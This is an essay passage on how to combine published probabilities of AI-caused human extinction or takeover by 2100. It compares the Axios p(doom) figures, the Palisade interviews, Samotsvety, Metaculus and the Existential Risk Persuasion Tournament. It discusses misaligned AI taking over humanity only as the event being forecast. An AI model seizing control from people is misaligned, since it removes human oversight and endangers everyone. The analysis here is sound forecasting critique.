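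Lists of individual p(doom) figures are less suitable for averaging. Axios printed numbers for four people: 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton. With midpoints used for the ranges, the median is 19%, the mean is 38% and the geometric mean of odds is 76%, because Yampolskiy's odds are almost 10,000 to 1. The calculation excludes Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is less likely than a nuclear holocaust but gave no percentage. People who find the question silly rarely give one, so such lists omit many of the lowest estimates.

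Interviews have the same problem. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. It also acknowledged that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Shendruk objects that a percentage makes a personal belief sound like a scientific result. That is a good reason to print the speaker's name and exact words next to the number, and never to average the number with survey results.

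Samotsvety's 2022 forecast is closer to a proper combined estimate. Eleven forecasters with good forecasting records, most of whom had read at least parts of Carlsmith's report and discussed it over several weeks, gave their probabilities that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe before sufficiently advanced AI exists. The organiser removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gave 25%. Even after the reading and discussion, the answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so 25% is a poor summary of what the eleven believed.

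The organiser also published a separate result for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. Their estimate was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole team, so the choice of members mattered a great deal. One reader asked why the team's figure was about ten times the 2% to 2.5% that Metaculus implied. The replies were about the forecasters' skill and incentives, but part of the gap is explained by the events being estimated. The team's figure was for an AI takeover, which could happen without the near-extinction that Metaculus's figure covered, defined as the death of at least 95% of humanity.

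Michael Dickens looked for an aggregate forecast he could adopt, as he does for elections, and concluded that none exists. The forecasts he found were out of date, changed with the wording of the question or disagreed with one another. He decided to trust his own estimate of a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, although he called his numbers poorly thought out.

Dickens is right that no reliable aggregate exists, but some of the disagreement he describes comes from comparing different events. Four sources estimate the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their estimates fall between about 2% and 12%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the range for "doom". Dickens's own estimate of 50% also has most of the faults he finds in the others, since it has no track record behind it and comes from one person who already worries about AI.

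### A combined estimate fit to publish

A careful author who needs a figure for extinction by 2100 could write something like this:

Published forecasts do not support a single probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts predate ChatGPT, the median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right should use the mean of the two medians, about 1.7%, but few forecasters may hold that view, and about one answer in twenty across the tournament was above 37%. The calculations below therefore use 0.38% and 3% as separate cases. For the wider event of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the same groups gave 2.13% and 12%. In 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert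 AI Panel gave 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Metaculus forecasts from 2025 and 2026 imply about 9%. These forecasters have read many of the same arguments and estimates, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. The figures above exclude the 10% median from the December 2024 survey of AI researchers because it also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline.
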